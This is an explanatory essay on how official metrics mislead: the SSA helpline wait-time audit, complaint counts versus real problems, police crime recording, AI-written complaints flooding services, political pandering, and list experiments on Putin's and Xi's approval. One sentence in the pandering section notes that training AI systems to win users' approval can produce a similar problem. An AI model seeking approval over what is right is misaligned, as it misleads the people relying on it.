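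The agency's internal watchdog explained these rules in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had held and made 23.8 million callbacks. About seven in ten of the people they spoke to had therefore taken a callback. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives average waits of 59 minutes for people who held and 111 minutes for a callback. Counting callbacks first as zero and then in full gives two very different averages:

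(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 96 minutes

The first is close to the official average for the year, which Nextgov reports as 15.9 minutes and the audit's appendix as 15. The appendix also gives a slightly shorter callback wait, 108.6 minutes, which lowers the second result to 95. These differences may come from rounding or from how each source averaged the months. A simple average of the audit's twelve monthly speeds, for example, is 16.0.

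A fairer average would count time spent waiting for a callback, but at less than its full length. Someone waiting for a callback can cook dinner, so an hour's wait is less of a burden than an hour on hold. But she has to keep her phone with her, and SSA does not tell her when to expect the call. If a minute of waiting for a callback is w times as bad as a minute on hold, the average wait is about 17 + 78w minutes. SSA in effect sets w at zero, which gives about 17 minutes. Setting it at a quarter would give about 36.

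Counting callbacks as zero waits also gives officials an easy way to improve the figure without answering anyone sooner. If 100 callers each face an hour's wait and 50 accept callbacks, the average speed of answer is 30 minutes. If 75 accept, it falls to 15 minutes. SSA's strategic plan for 2022 to 2026 made reducing this figure a performance goal. There is no evidence that the agency promoted callbacks for that reason, and many callers prefer them. However, SSA offers callbacks only when the expected wait is over five minutes, so the waits counted as zero are the longer ones.

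### Calls that ended without help

The helpline received nearly 94 million calls during the year, and about 25 million ended without service. SSA classed 21.3 million calls as abandoned in the queue. Some of these callers hung up, and others missed three callback attempts. SSA also counts a call as abandoned when it fails to return it by the end of the day, even if the caller was available all day, because it then cancels the callback request.

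About 3 million more calls got a message saying to call later because the queues were full. These are counts of calls, not people, so someone who heard the message and got through an hour later would appear among both the failures and the successes.

Leaving out abandoned calls tends to lower the average wait. Suppose ten callers face waits of 10, 20, 30 minutes and so on up to 100, and anyone still on hold after 45 minutes hangs up. The four who get through wait 25 minutes on average, but the average for all ten would have been 55 if nobody had hung up. In the real data, callers who gave up had waited an average of 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month.

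Turning callers away can also shorten the queue for those who get in. In March 2025, SSA's busy rate for calls to employees rose to 29.4%, while the average speed of answer improved from 26.1 minutes to 19.7. The auditors attributed the busy messages to a surge in calls, partly because a new law had affected the benefits of over 3 million people. But SSA can set how many callers each queue holds, so it could in principle improve its average speed of answer by letting fewer people wait.

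### Callers nobody surveyed

SSA served 68 million callers in fiscal year 2025, 65% more than the year before, and automation accounts for all of the increase. Automated systems handled about 300,000 calls a month in 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, partly through a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. These figures imply that employees served about 33 million callers in 2025, down from roughly 37 million in 2024. Both numbers are estimates, because the auditors did not check the 2024 data and SSA counted some automated calls more than once until April 2025.

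Many people who used the automated system surely got what they wanted, such as the status of a claim, but SSA can't say how many because it offered its post-call survey only to people who spoke to an employee. Federal rules require a survey for each priority service, but the survey doesn't have to reach every kind of caller. SSA did review transcripts of automated calls and collect comments through its website, but the web form covers all its services together. SSA also classed a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hung up without giving a response or completing a task, so it apparently counted a caller who got a useless answer and gave up as "served".

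Among callers who answered the survey, 87% said SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact. If they were typical of everyone who spoke to an employee, employees resolved about 29 million calls the first time, or 31% of all calls to the helpline. Another 35 million callers used only the automated system, and nobody asked them whether it had helped.

### What SSA removed from its website

SSA had five commissioners or acting commissioners in fiscal year 2025, and they disagreed about what to publish. The audit's appendix gives examples of what the public could see:

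| Month | Telephone figures on SSA's performance page |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Average speed of answer |
| March 2025 | Average speed of answer, share of callers who reached an employee, and 13 others, including hold and callback waits |
| April 2025 | Average speed of answer, live waits updated every two minutes, and charts that included callback waits |
| July 2025 | Average speed of answer, automated calls, total callers served, and share of calls answered within set times |
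| August 2025 | Average speed of answer, calls handled by employees, and charts comparing earlier years |

The Washington Post's *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics* (2025) puts the main cut in June, not July, based on archived copies of the page. The page had been just as sparse in October 2024, under the previous administration. But SSA removed the callback figures while it was still collecting them and while seven in ten of the people its employees served were using callbacks.

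Frank Bisignano, the commissioner since May 2025, told lawmakers that he had changed the metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling. Long waits probably do deter some people. But the new page urged people to use the website instead of calling and advertised a wait of "0 minutes" online. The live figures had also let callers see when the queue was long and try again later.

### Accurate or misleading?

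The audit concluded that SSA's published telephone figures were accurate and that its service had improved. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, the agency claimed to have cut the "average wait time" from 30 minutes in January to seven in September. The audit reported those figures as average speed of answer. Bisignano told Fox News that Warren had been "completely wrong".

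Warren accused him of lying and said that waits were more than three times as long as he had claimed. Her comparison is correct for callers who stayed on hold, since 59 minutes is 3.7 times 15.9 minutes. Her staff had tested the line in June and waited an average of 105 minutes without a callback. The inspector general's average for callers who stayed on hold that month was 64.5 minutes, so her staff may have been unlucky or made only a few calls.

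The auditors recalculated SSA's figures from its own data and got the same results, which shows that SSA had followed its definition. Warren had also asked whether the public was getting complete information, but the audit's stated objective covers only accuracy and changes in performance. The auditors compared what SSA published with its internal data, but did not say in their conclusion whether the published information was complete. They made no recommendations.

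SSA's critics are right that the label is misleading. A caller who reads "average wait time: 7 minutes" will expect to speak to someone in about seven minutes. In September 2025, callers waited 19 minutes on average if they held and 62 minutes if they took a callback.

### The measure missing from the audit

In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that the inspector general had planned to publish a better measure, "total wait time", the overall time callers took to reach an employee. It ranged from 46 minutes to over two hours in 2025, according to the Post's account of an unpublished draft, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams. The measure disappeared from the draft after SSA reviewed it. The Post found the deletion in the file's version history, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things*.

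That headline goes further than the evidence, which shows when someone deleted the measure but not who asked for the change or why. Auditors normally let agencies comment on a draft, and SSA could have argued in good faith that waiting for a callback is different from holding. But the published audit never mentions the measure, so readers cannot judge whether dropping it was justified. The inspector general's independence was already in doubt. Nancy Altman, president of the advocacy group Social Security Works, pointed out in the group's *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage* (2026) that Trump had fired the agency's previous inspector general.

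The deletion hid less than it might have, because the published audit still contains enough data to estimate the missing measure. In September 2025 the average speed of answer was 7 minutes and people who held waited 19. If everyone else counted as zero, about 37% of callers must have held. The other 63% waited 62 minutes for a callback, which makes the overall average 46 minutes. The same method works for other months:

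| Average minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Wait of people who held | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |
| Estimated wait of everyone who reached an employee | 95 | 137 | 46 |

The September and January estimates match the range in the draft, so the draft's two figures were probably for the best and worst months.

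The SSA Office of the Inspector General's next *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) repeated that the published figures were accurate. It also explained that counting callbacks as zero lowers the average and that 25 million calls had gone unserved. Its summary of the audit did not mention the deleted measure.

### How much the service improved

The table supports SSA's claim that service improved during 2025. Measuring from January makes the improvement look larger because of the surge in calls, but waits also fell by about half between October and September, whichever measure one uses. SSA's comparisons with earlier years are harder to assess. Bisignano often cites a wait of about 40 minutes, which was the figure for the worst month of fiscal year 2024. By the last month of that year, the average speed of answer had fallen to 12 minutes. Nobody has published comparable hold and callback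 times for 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much of the later fall came from more people taking callbacks.

Some of the improvement also came from moving staff. The number of employees available for the helpline fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June 2025. In July SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office workers a day to the phones, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. Those workers did no field office work on the days they answered phones. This could be the kind of trade-off Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people put less effort into work that a target doesn't cover. SSA said it had seen no major problems in field offices, but the auditors did not check.

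SSA's field office figures can mislead in a similar way. The agency said in December 2025 that visitors with an appointment waited six minutes on average, but in June its website had listed an average wait of 34 days to get an appointment.

### The figures for 2026

For fiscal year 2026, SSA reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes, down from 28 minutes in 2024, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). It also reported no busy messages in the last six months of the year, which would be a gain for callers. AMAC, a conservative membership group for older Americans, described the 5.6 minutes as the "average wait time" in *SSA Reports Shorter Wait Times, Smaller Disability Backlog in 2026* (2026).

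Outsiders still disagree about how good the service is. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) publicised an investigation by Democratic senators that found waits more than ten times as long as those on SSA's website. The senators have a political interest in that result, but it is plausible, since callbacks in September 2025 took about nine times as long as the average speed of answer. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, told The Daily Upside that such large gains after deep staff cuts were hard to believe (*Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*, 2026). According to the same article, some independent observers saw at least a slight improvement.

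At the end of October 2026, days before the midterm elections, Bisignano emailed people with online Social Security accounts. He called the year the agency's best in 91 years and credited Trump, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). SSA's dashboard showed that the number of people waiting for a disability appeal hearing had risen from about 281,000 to 358,000 over the previous 12 months.

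## Does a fall in complaints mean fewer problems?

A fall in complaints means fewer problems only if people are still as likely to report a problem and officials are still as likely to record it, and often they are not. About 25 million calls to Social Security's helpline ended without service in one year, and most of those callers presumably never wrote to anyone about it. In Chicago, fewer people completed complaints against the police after the complaints office moved. In England and Wales, the police failed to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them.

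The relationship between complaints and problems is simple:

complaints = problems × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of problems that end up in the agency's count. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 mistakes in a year and 8% of them lead to a recorded complaint, so the office counts 800. If it makes as many mistakes the next year but the rate drops to 4%, it counts 400, and the head of the office can truthfully announce that complaints have halved. Complaints can even fall while the service gets worse, since 12,000 mistakes at a rate of 6% produce 720 complaints.

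Before a mistake enters the count, someone has to notice it, start a complaint and finish it, and then an official has to record it. If people notice half of the mistakes, 40% of those who notice start a complaint, half of those finish, and officials record 80% of what reaches them, the reporting rate is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08

Because the steps multiply, halving any one of them halves the complaints.

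### What stops people complaining

Complaining takes effort, and someone who has to find a reference number, print a form and take an afternoon off work may decide that a £20 mistake isn't worth reporting. Other people are afraid to complain. A tenant may worry that his landlord will evict him, and a prisoner has to go on living with the guards he accuses. Some people don't realise that anything went wrong. Others have complained before and got no reply, so they probably won't write again.

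A chatbot can affect all of these. It could raise the reporting rate by telling people they have a right to complain and filling in the form for them. It could also unintentionally lower the rate, as a kind clerk can leave people unaware that they have a reason to complain. If a woman asks why her payment is £60 short, and the chatbot apologises and explains that payments can vary, she may never learn that the office misread her form. Another caller might give up on the chatbot before reaching a clerk who would have logged his complaint.

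An agency could test whether fewer complaints mean fewer problems by randomly assigning callers to a chatbot or a clerk, then checking a sample of cases from each group for mistakes. If the chatbot's callers complained half as often but had just as many mistakes in their cases, the chatbot would have lowered the reporting rate without reducing the number of problems.

### A longer trip to the complaints office

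Effort is easier to study than fear because researchers can measure some kinds of it by the distance people have to travel. Ba (2020), in *Going the Extra Mile*, used distance to study complaints against the police in Chicago. People could start a complaint by telephone, by post, online or at a police station, but from the end of 2010 they also had to go to the oversight agency's office and sign a sworn statement that it was true. If they didn't, the agency ended the investigation, classed the complaint as "not sustained" and left no record of it on the officer's disciplinary history.

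In December 2011 the agency moved its office about five miles, from the South Side to the Near West Side. The old office was near two subway lines, while the new one had only a bus and was farther from the neighbourhoods with the most complaints. The share of complainants who signed fell from 50.7% to 43.7%. If the same number of people had started complaints before and after the move, the agency would have investigated about 14% fewer afterwards.

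Other things may have changed in Chicago at the same time, so Ba compared areas where the trip got longer with areas where it got shorter. An extra 3.6 miles reduced the chance of a signature by 8.6%, which would lower the average from 46% to about 42%. The reduction was 6.2% for people who accused officers of violating their rights, for example by using excessive force, and 16.3% for people who said the police had failed to help them. When Ba tested an imaginary move in May 2011, the effect was small and not statistically significant, which suggests that the real move caused the drop. The distances are rough because the data give the location of each incident, not the complainant's home.

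Distance seems to have deterred black complainants most. For every extra 3.6 miles, they were about 40% less likely to sign a complaint about a failure to help, while Ba found no significant effect on white complainants. Black complainants also had less reason to expect success, since the agency upheld 2.7% of their allegations about violations of their rights, compared with 30.4% of white complainants'. Ba also suggests that people in Hispanic neighbourhoods may avoid complaining because they fear exposing undocumented relatives or friends to the immigration authorities.

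In mostly non-white areas, the police used force more often the farther the area was from the office. Ba interprets this as a sign that officers are more aggressive where they are harder to monitor. If so, a longer trip led to more incidents but lowered the share that people reported, and a police chief who tracked only completed complaints might have thought his officers were behaving better.

Ba also used a model to estimate what would happen if the city stopped requiring a signed statement and nothing else changed. The share of complaints investigated would rise by about 38% for failures to help and 5% for the more serious accusations. The real effect might differ, since officers might behave differently if they expected more investigations.

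### Reports that the police do not record

Even if people report a problem, officials may not count it. When a victim reports a crime to the police, for example, an officer decides whether to record it. In 2014 the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, then called HMIC, published its largest check on these decisions, which covered over 8,000 reports of crime, according to its *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or over 800,000 a year. The figure was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence.

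The police can also cancel a recorded crime if new evidence shows that it never happened. The inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and found that 664 were wrong, including over 200 in rape cases. In more than 800 cases they found no evidence that anyone had told the victim about the decision. A woman who wasn't told might think detectives were still looking for her attacker, and so would have no reason to complain.

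The inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation but found relatively little hard evidence of it. They blamed recording errors mainly on weak supervision and officers who did not know the rules, though several forces admitted that pressure to meet targets had distorted recording in the past. A count can therefore be badly wrong without much deliberate manipulation.

Recording has since improved. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, by the same inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, up from 80.5% in 2014. For violent crime the share rose from 66.9% to 93.6%. If people had reported the same number of violent crimes in both periods, the official count would have risen by 40%. A minister who didn't know about the change in recording could have concluded that the country was becoming much more violent. The inspectors estimate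 that the police still failed to record about 285,000 crimes in the year to March 2025.

New York's figures are more disputed. In 1994 its police department introduced Compstat, a system in which senior officers question local commanders about the latest crime figures for their precincts. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, emailed an anonymous survey to 4,069 retired officers, of whom nearly half replied, and analysed 1,770 of the responses. They asked whether the officers personally knew of reports that someone had changed to make the crime figures look better:

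| Year of retirement | Knew of changed reports |
|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% |

The retired officers described some of the methods. Supervisors recorded thefts as "lost property", or split a robbery into two lesser offences, an assault and a theft. Some victims were told they had to go to the station to report a crime, which adds effort, as Chicago's signature requirement did.

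The survey cannot show how many reports the police changed. Officers may have counted changes they had only heard about, and several may have known of the same report. Retired officers with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. But hospital records are another reason to doubt the official figures. Emergency-room visits for assault rose 90%, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial fall in assaults. Changes in where people went for treatment or how hospitals classified injuries could explain some of that rise.

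On the other side, Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* notes that claims of systematic manipulation seem at odds with research by the criminologist Franklin Zimring on the city's long fall in crime. Crime could have fallen a lot while officers also under-reported it. For example, if crimes fell from 100 to 30 and the police then left out a third of the 30, they would report a fall of 80% when the real one was 70%. The rising share of officers who knew of changed reports also fits better with a growing problem than with a constant one, although almost a third knew of some even before Compstat.

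China's central government used to rank local areas by how many residents took their grievances to the authorities in Beijing. Because a bad ranking could hurt their careers, local officials had a reason to solve residents' problems, but it was often quicker to stop people from petitioning. Officials sent people to intercept petitioners and take them home, and detained some petitioners illegally. The government abandoned the rankings in 2013.

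### When many complaints are a good sign

Ombudsmen often treat a low number of complaints as a possible warning sign. The Housing Ombudsman investigates complaints against social landlords in England, and its *Complaint Handling Code* became binding on those landlords in April 2024. Paragraph 3.3 begins, "High volumes of complaints must not be seen as a negative", and explains that they can indicate a well-publicised and accessible process. It continues, "Low complaint volumes are potentially a sign that residents are unable to complain."

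Other parts of the code are meant to keep the reporting rate from falling. The code defines a complaint as "an expression of dissatisfaction, however made", and tenants can complain to any member of staff without using the word. Landlords cannot add an informal stage before the official two, and every year they must publish a summary of the types of complaints they refused to accept. An earlier version let landlords leave a complaint unlogged if they agreed another approach with the tenant. The Housing Ombudsman's *FAQs on the Complaint Handling Code* says this option was dropped to reduce barriers and make the reporting of complaint volumes consistent.

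The code still excludes some dissatisfaction from the complaint count. If a tenant asks for a repair, the landlord records a service request, which becomes a complaint only if she is unhappy with the response. Criticism in a survey does not count as a complaint either, though the landlord should tell the tenant how to make one where possible. A tenant could therefore give her landlord the lowest rating in a survey, write that her ceiling has leaked for six months, and not appear in the complaint figures. A landlord could find out more about such problems by telephoning the tenants who report them.

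The ombudsman's wording is careful, since high volumes only "can" indicate an open process. A landlord with damp flats and broken lifts will also get many complaints, and could quote paragraph 3.3 to excuse them. Imagine three landlords with 10,000 homes each, and a survey that estimates how many tenants had a serious problem that year:

| | Complaints | Problems found by the survey | Reporting rate |
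|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord A | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Landlord B | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Landlord C | 400 | 4,000 | 10% |

Landlord A has the fewest problems, and its tenants are the most likely to report them. B has twice as many problems but hears about very few. Judged on complaint volume, however, B looks best and A and C look equally bad. The actual differences between the landlords appear only in the column that does not depend on complaints.

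### How to tell which reading is right

A fall in complaints is good evidence of improvement when people notice the problem easily, lose little by reporting it, and report it in the same way as before. Missed bin collections nearly meet these conditions, since residents can see that the bin is still full and a complaint takes a minute. If the council has kept the same form and telephone line, and complaints halve, it has probably missed fewer bins. The same drop would be much weaker evidence of fewer wrong benefit decisions, because many claimants don't know that a decision was wrong.

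A rise in complaints is more likely to reflect openness when it follows a new way to complain, a publicity campaign or a wider definition of a complaint. It is more likely to mean more problems when the complaints process has not changed, or when complaints rise in one office but not in others.

To decide between the readings, an agency needs an estimate of problems that doesn't depend on complaints. Independent reviewers can check a random sample of decisions, which catches mistakes that nobody noticed. For problems people do notice, the agency can survey the public and ask whether they had a problem, whether they reported it and, if not, why not. The Crime Survey for England and Wales does this for crime. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* recommended that the national statistics office work with the inspectorate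 and the Home Office to find out why the survey and police figures sometimes show different trends. Records kept by a different body, such as New York's hospitals, can provide another check.

The share of complaints that an outside body upholds can also help explain a fall in complaints. Suppose an ombudsman upholds 240 of 800 complaints, or 30%. If the agency makes half as many mistakes and nothing else changes, the ombudsman might uphold 120 of 400, still 30%. But if a new obstacle discourages people with weaker cases, the ombudsman might uphold 180 of 400, or 45%. A rising share of upheld complaints alongside a falling volume is therefore a warning sign that complaining has become harder. Ba found something similar in black residential areas of Chicago, where investigators were more likely to uphold complaints about incidents farther from the office. But this test can fail, because fear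 may keep away the people with the strongest cases.

Agencies should also publish how many people started a complaint without finishing it. In Chicago, that number would have shown the effect of the office move within months.

### Complaints written by AI

These barriers make complaining harder, but AI is now making it easier. Someone who struggles with official letters can ask a chatbot to write one that cites the relevant law, and an AI agent may be able to submit it for them. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for public services strained by an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests. They searched 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them, including 19 in courts and legal services and 10 in complaints and reports to regulators.

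A case qualified only if officials or a credible outside source had attributed the surge to AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the initial 2,288 services met this test. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text and then submitted it themselves. German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

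The study does not establish how common these surges are or how much AI contributed to them. Officials may blame AI for a rise that has other causes, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. But people very likely complain more when complaints become easier to make. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting city services in Boston that raised the number of reports by 33%, which does not mean that the city's streets had become a third worse.

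If AI doubles the reporting rate in the benefits office from 8% to 16%, complaints rise from 800 to 1,600 while the office makes the same 10,000 mistakes. Some of the extra complaints will be about mistakes that people would once have put up with, which is a gain. Others will be unfounded, because a model can write a confident letter about a rule that doesn't exist. The formula then needs another term:

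complaints = problems × reporting rate + unfounded complaints

An agency that receives 1,600 complaints but has staff to handle only 800 can easily justify making it harder to complain. Governments did this in 14 of the 84 cases, through measures such as fees, limits or blocked submissions. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Such measures are much quicker to introduce than a redesigned service, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to work. But they deter poorer people and people less comfortable with computers the most.

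Some invented figures show how such a barrier can harm people while the total looks normal. Suppose that half of 10,000 mistakes affect people who use AI and half affect people who don't. At first both groups complain about 8% of them, which makes 400 complaints each. AI then triples the first group's rate, so the office receives 1,200 complaints from them and 400 from the others. It responds by requiring a signature in person, which halves both numbers. The total is back to 800, but people without AI now make 200 complaints instead of 400. Software cannot easily get round an in-person signature, so the requirement may appeal to an overloaded agency. In Chicago, the distance most deterred black residents asking for help.

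Schmitz and colleagues suggest that governments should instead prepare by connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems, so that software can limit how many requests each person makes. This would stop one company or troublemaker from filing thousands of complaints, without making anyone else travel. An identity system takes years to build where none exists, and a limit on requests would do nothing about a single letter of 4,000 pages. For long letters, a short form asking what went wrong and what the person wants done would help more, provided people who can't use the form can still telephone.

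## What do approval ratings tell a government, and what do they hide?

An approval poll reaches people who would never write to a complaints office, because the pollster contacts them. But people usually have to judge a decision long before they can see its results. A government that tries to maximise its approval rating may therefore choose a popular policy over one it has good reason to think is better. In countries where people fear the government, some may tell the pollster whatever seems safe.

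### A wall or a reservoir

Suppose a town keeps flooding, and the mayor can build either a higher wall along the river or a reservoir upstream. Only one will work. Residents think there is a 60% chance that the wall is the one that will work. The mayor's engineers, who are right 80% of the time, recommend the reservoir.

In 100 such towns, the wall would be right in 60 and the reservoir in 40. Engineers would recommend the reservoir in 32 of the 40 towns that need it, and wrongly in 12 of the other 60. The chance that the reservoir is right is therefore:

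32 ÷ (32 + 12) ≈ 0.73

A mayor who wants to keep the town dry should build the reservoir, but the wall would earn a higher approval rating next month, because residents still prefer it and nobody will know who was right until the next big flood. Mayors would choose the right defence in 80 of the 100 towns if they always followed their engineers, but in only 60 if they always built the wall.

Pandering means choosing a popular policy that you believe is wrong. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts modelled it in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001) and showed why even sensible voters might reward it. Voters want a well-informed mayor but cannot see what he knows. Suppose half of all mayors always learn the right answer, the other half have engineers who are right 80% of the time, and all of them act on what they learn. If the better-informed mayors would build the wall in 60 towns out of 100, the others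 would build it in 56. Residents who see a wall going up should therefore put the chance that their mayor is better informed at 52%, and residents who see a reservoir should put it at 48%. That difference could affect the result of a close election. Stanford GSB (2011), the business school where Shotts teaches, summed up the advice for politicians as "When in doubt, do the popular thing."

The mayor could publish the engineers' report. If residents trusted it as much as he does, they would also be 73% sure of the reservoir, and he would have no reason to pander. But residents may doubt a report that the mayor paid for, so he would do better to ask an independent body to write it.

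### When officials have no reason to pander

Whether the mayor panders depends on how likely residents are to find out who was right, and on how close the election is. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a big flood before the vote. If it comes, it settles the argument:

| The mayor's position | Chance of winning with the wall | Chance of winning with the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Far ahead, so he loses only if a flood proves him wrong | 64% | 86% |
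| Level, so without a flood the wall wins and the reservoir loses | 64% | 36% |
| Far behind, so he wins only if a flood proves him right | 14% | 36% |

Only the mayor in a close race gains by building the wall, and even he should choose the reservoir if the chance of a flood is above about 69%. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later found a similar pattern among American presidents. According to Newswise, presidents whose approval was well above or well below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions, and presidents followed public opinion more closely as re-election approached.

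A government that aims for a high rating every month is always in the position of a mayor in a close race, since few policies show their results within a month. Software that adjusted policies to a daily rating would make this worse. Training AI systems to win their users' approval can create a similar problem.

Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), studied officials who know the right policy but may not share the voters' aims. An official makes two decisions, and voters can replace her between them. She panders only if she values another term more than getting the decision she wants now. Suppose that voters are 60% sure which policy is right and that 70% of officials share their aims. The model then gives the average number of right decisions out of two:

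| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An official whom voters cannot remove | 1.40 |
| An elected official who always does the popular thing | 1.30 |
| An elected official who does what she prefers | 1.44 |
| An elected official whose results voters are likely to see in time | 1.70 |

The elected official who always panders makes the first decision as the voters would and the second as she likes. Her result is therefore always the average of the results under a referendum and under an official whom voters cannot remove. With these numbers, she does worse than the unremovable official. With other numbers she might do better, but then a referendum would do better still.

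Elections work best when voters quickly learn the results of a policy. If an official values another term twice as much as getting her way now, and voters have at least a 50% chance of learning the result in time, every official chooses the right policy, including those who do not share the voters' aims. If that chance is 25% or less, officials may always do the popular thing. Between 25% and 50%, officials who share the voters' aims choose the right policy, and the others sometimes do.

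Maskin and Tirole suggest that independent evaluators such as the GAO can improve elected officials' decisions by making voters more likely to learn the results. They also point out that an official who intends to do the popular thing has a reason to pay for polls but no reason to pay for research into which policy is right.

Pandering can also hurt minorities. Suppose a new road would run past the homes of 20 residents, costing each of them £1,000, and would be worth £100 to each of the town's other 80 residents. The town would lose £12,000 overall, but 80% of residents would approve. In the model, decisions like this are best left to officials whom voters cannot remove, such as judges, if the harm to the minority is large and likely enough.

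It is less clear how much real politicians pander. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that household electricity prices are lower in American states that elect their regulators than in states that appoint them. That may be good government, or regulators may be keeping bills low by neglecting maintenance that nobody will miss for years. In *Politicians Don't Pander*, reviewed in The American Prospect's *Guise and Pols*, the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue that politicians mostly pursue their own agendas and use polls to find the words that will sell them. If they are right, preference shaping is a greater danger than pandering.

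### Do people tell pollsters the truth?

Using approval ratings to measure public opinion assumes that people say what they think. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real political opinions, for example out of fear of the government. Researchers try to detect it with list experiments, which let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers.

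Frye and three colleagues used one to study support for Vladimir Putin in January 2015. They randomly divided about 1,600 Russians into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians and said how many of them they supported, but not which. The other group saw the same names plus Putin's. Someone who answered "two" had not told the interviewer whether Putin was one of them. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92, so the estimated support for Putin was:

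1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81%

When Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) asked respondents directly, 86% said they supported Putin. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, they concluded that his popularity was largely genuine.

The gap was much wider when the team repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, also asked about Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, as a check, because Russians have little reason to hide what they think of him. The ranges show results from different lists:

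| | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% |

Castro's support also dropped on the lists, although few Russians were probably afraid to criticise him. Researchers call this artificial deflation, which means that people tend to count too few items when the list is longer. For example, someone who supports three of the four people on a list may say "two" because he isn't paying close attention.

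If the whole drop for Castro was artificial, only the amount by which Putin's drop exceeded Castro's might be due to fear. In March 2021, the lists lowered Putin's measured support by 19 to 23 points and Castro's by 22. In June 2022, lists of names lowered Putin's by 21 points and Castro's by 14, while lists of statements lowered them by 29 and 31. On that assumption, fear explains at most about seven points of Putin's drop. Frye and colleagues cautiously concluded that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested.

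A result for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had just jailed, complicates this. In February 2021, 20% of Russians said they supported him when asked directly, and two list experiments put his support at 21% and 15%. If lists understate support for every politician, his real support was probably higher than 20%, and some of his supporters were hiding it. Alternatively, lists may distort the figures for different politicians by different amounts, in which case they cannot be used to establish how popular anyone is.

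List experiments are also imprecise. With about 1,600 people, the margin of error in these surveys was about two points for the direct question and about ten for the list. A list experiment of that size could easily fail to detect that one person in 20 was lying. Researchers would need about four times as many people to halve the margin. The method also doesn't protect people who support everyone on the list, or nobody, because the number they report reveals their answer.

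### High approval in China

Surveys in China that ask people directly find even higher approval. Cunningham, Saich and Turiel (2020), in *Understanding CCP Resilience*, reported eight rounds of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people. Harvard's Ash Center designed the survey and a Chinese polling firm carried it out. Between 2003 and 2016, satisfaction with the central government rose from 86% to 93%, and with township governments, the lowest level, from 44% to 70%. The questions covered governments as a whole, so the results are closer to approval ratings than to satisfaction scores for a service. China Daily, a state newspaper, publicised the figures in an article by Zhao (2020).

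Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), argue that fear of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) badly inflates approval ratings in China. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but list experiments, which conceal individual answers, put his support at between 65% and 70%. When asked directly, 86% agreed that China's system of government was better than any other they could think of, compared with just over 50% in the list experiments.

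The researchers call their estimates an upper bound, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. But if Chinese respondents also undercount long lists, the estimates are too low. The main text reports no placebo like the Castro question, and the gap of roughly 25 to 35 points is not much bigger than some of the gaps for Castro.

Careless answers could also distort the results, but probably not by enough to explain them. People who choose a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5 whatever they think, so their answers pull every estimate towards 50%. To bring 94% down to 67%, about six in ten people would have to answer at random. Carter and colleagues got much the same results when they left out inattentive respondents.

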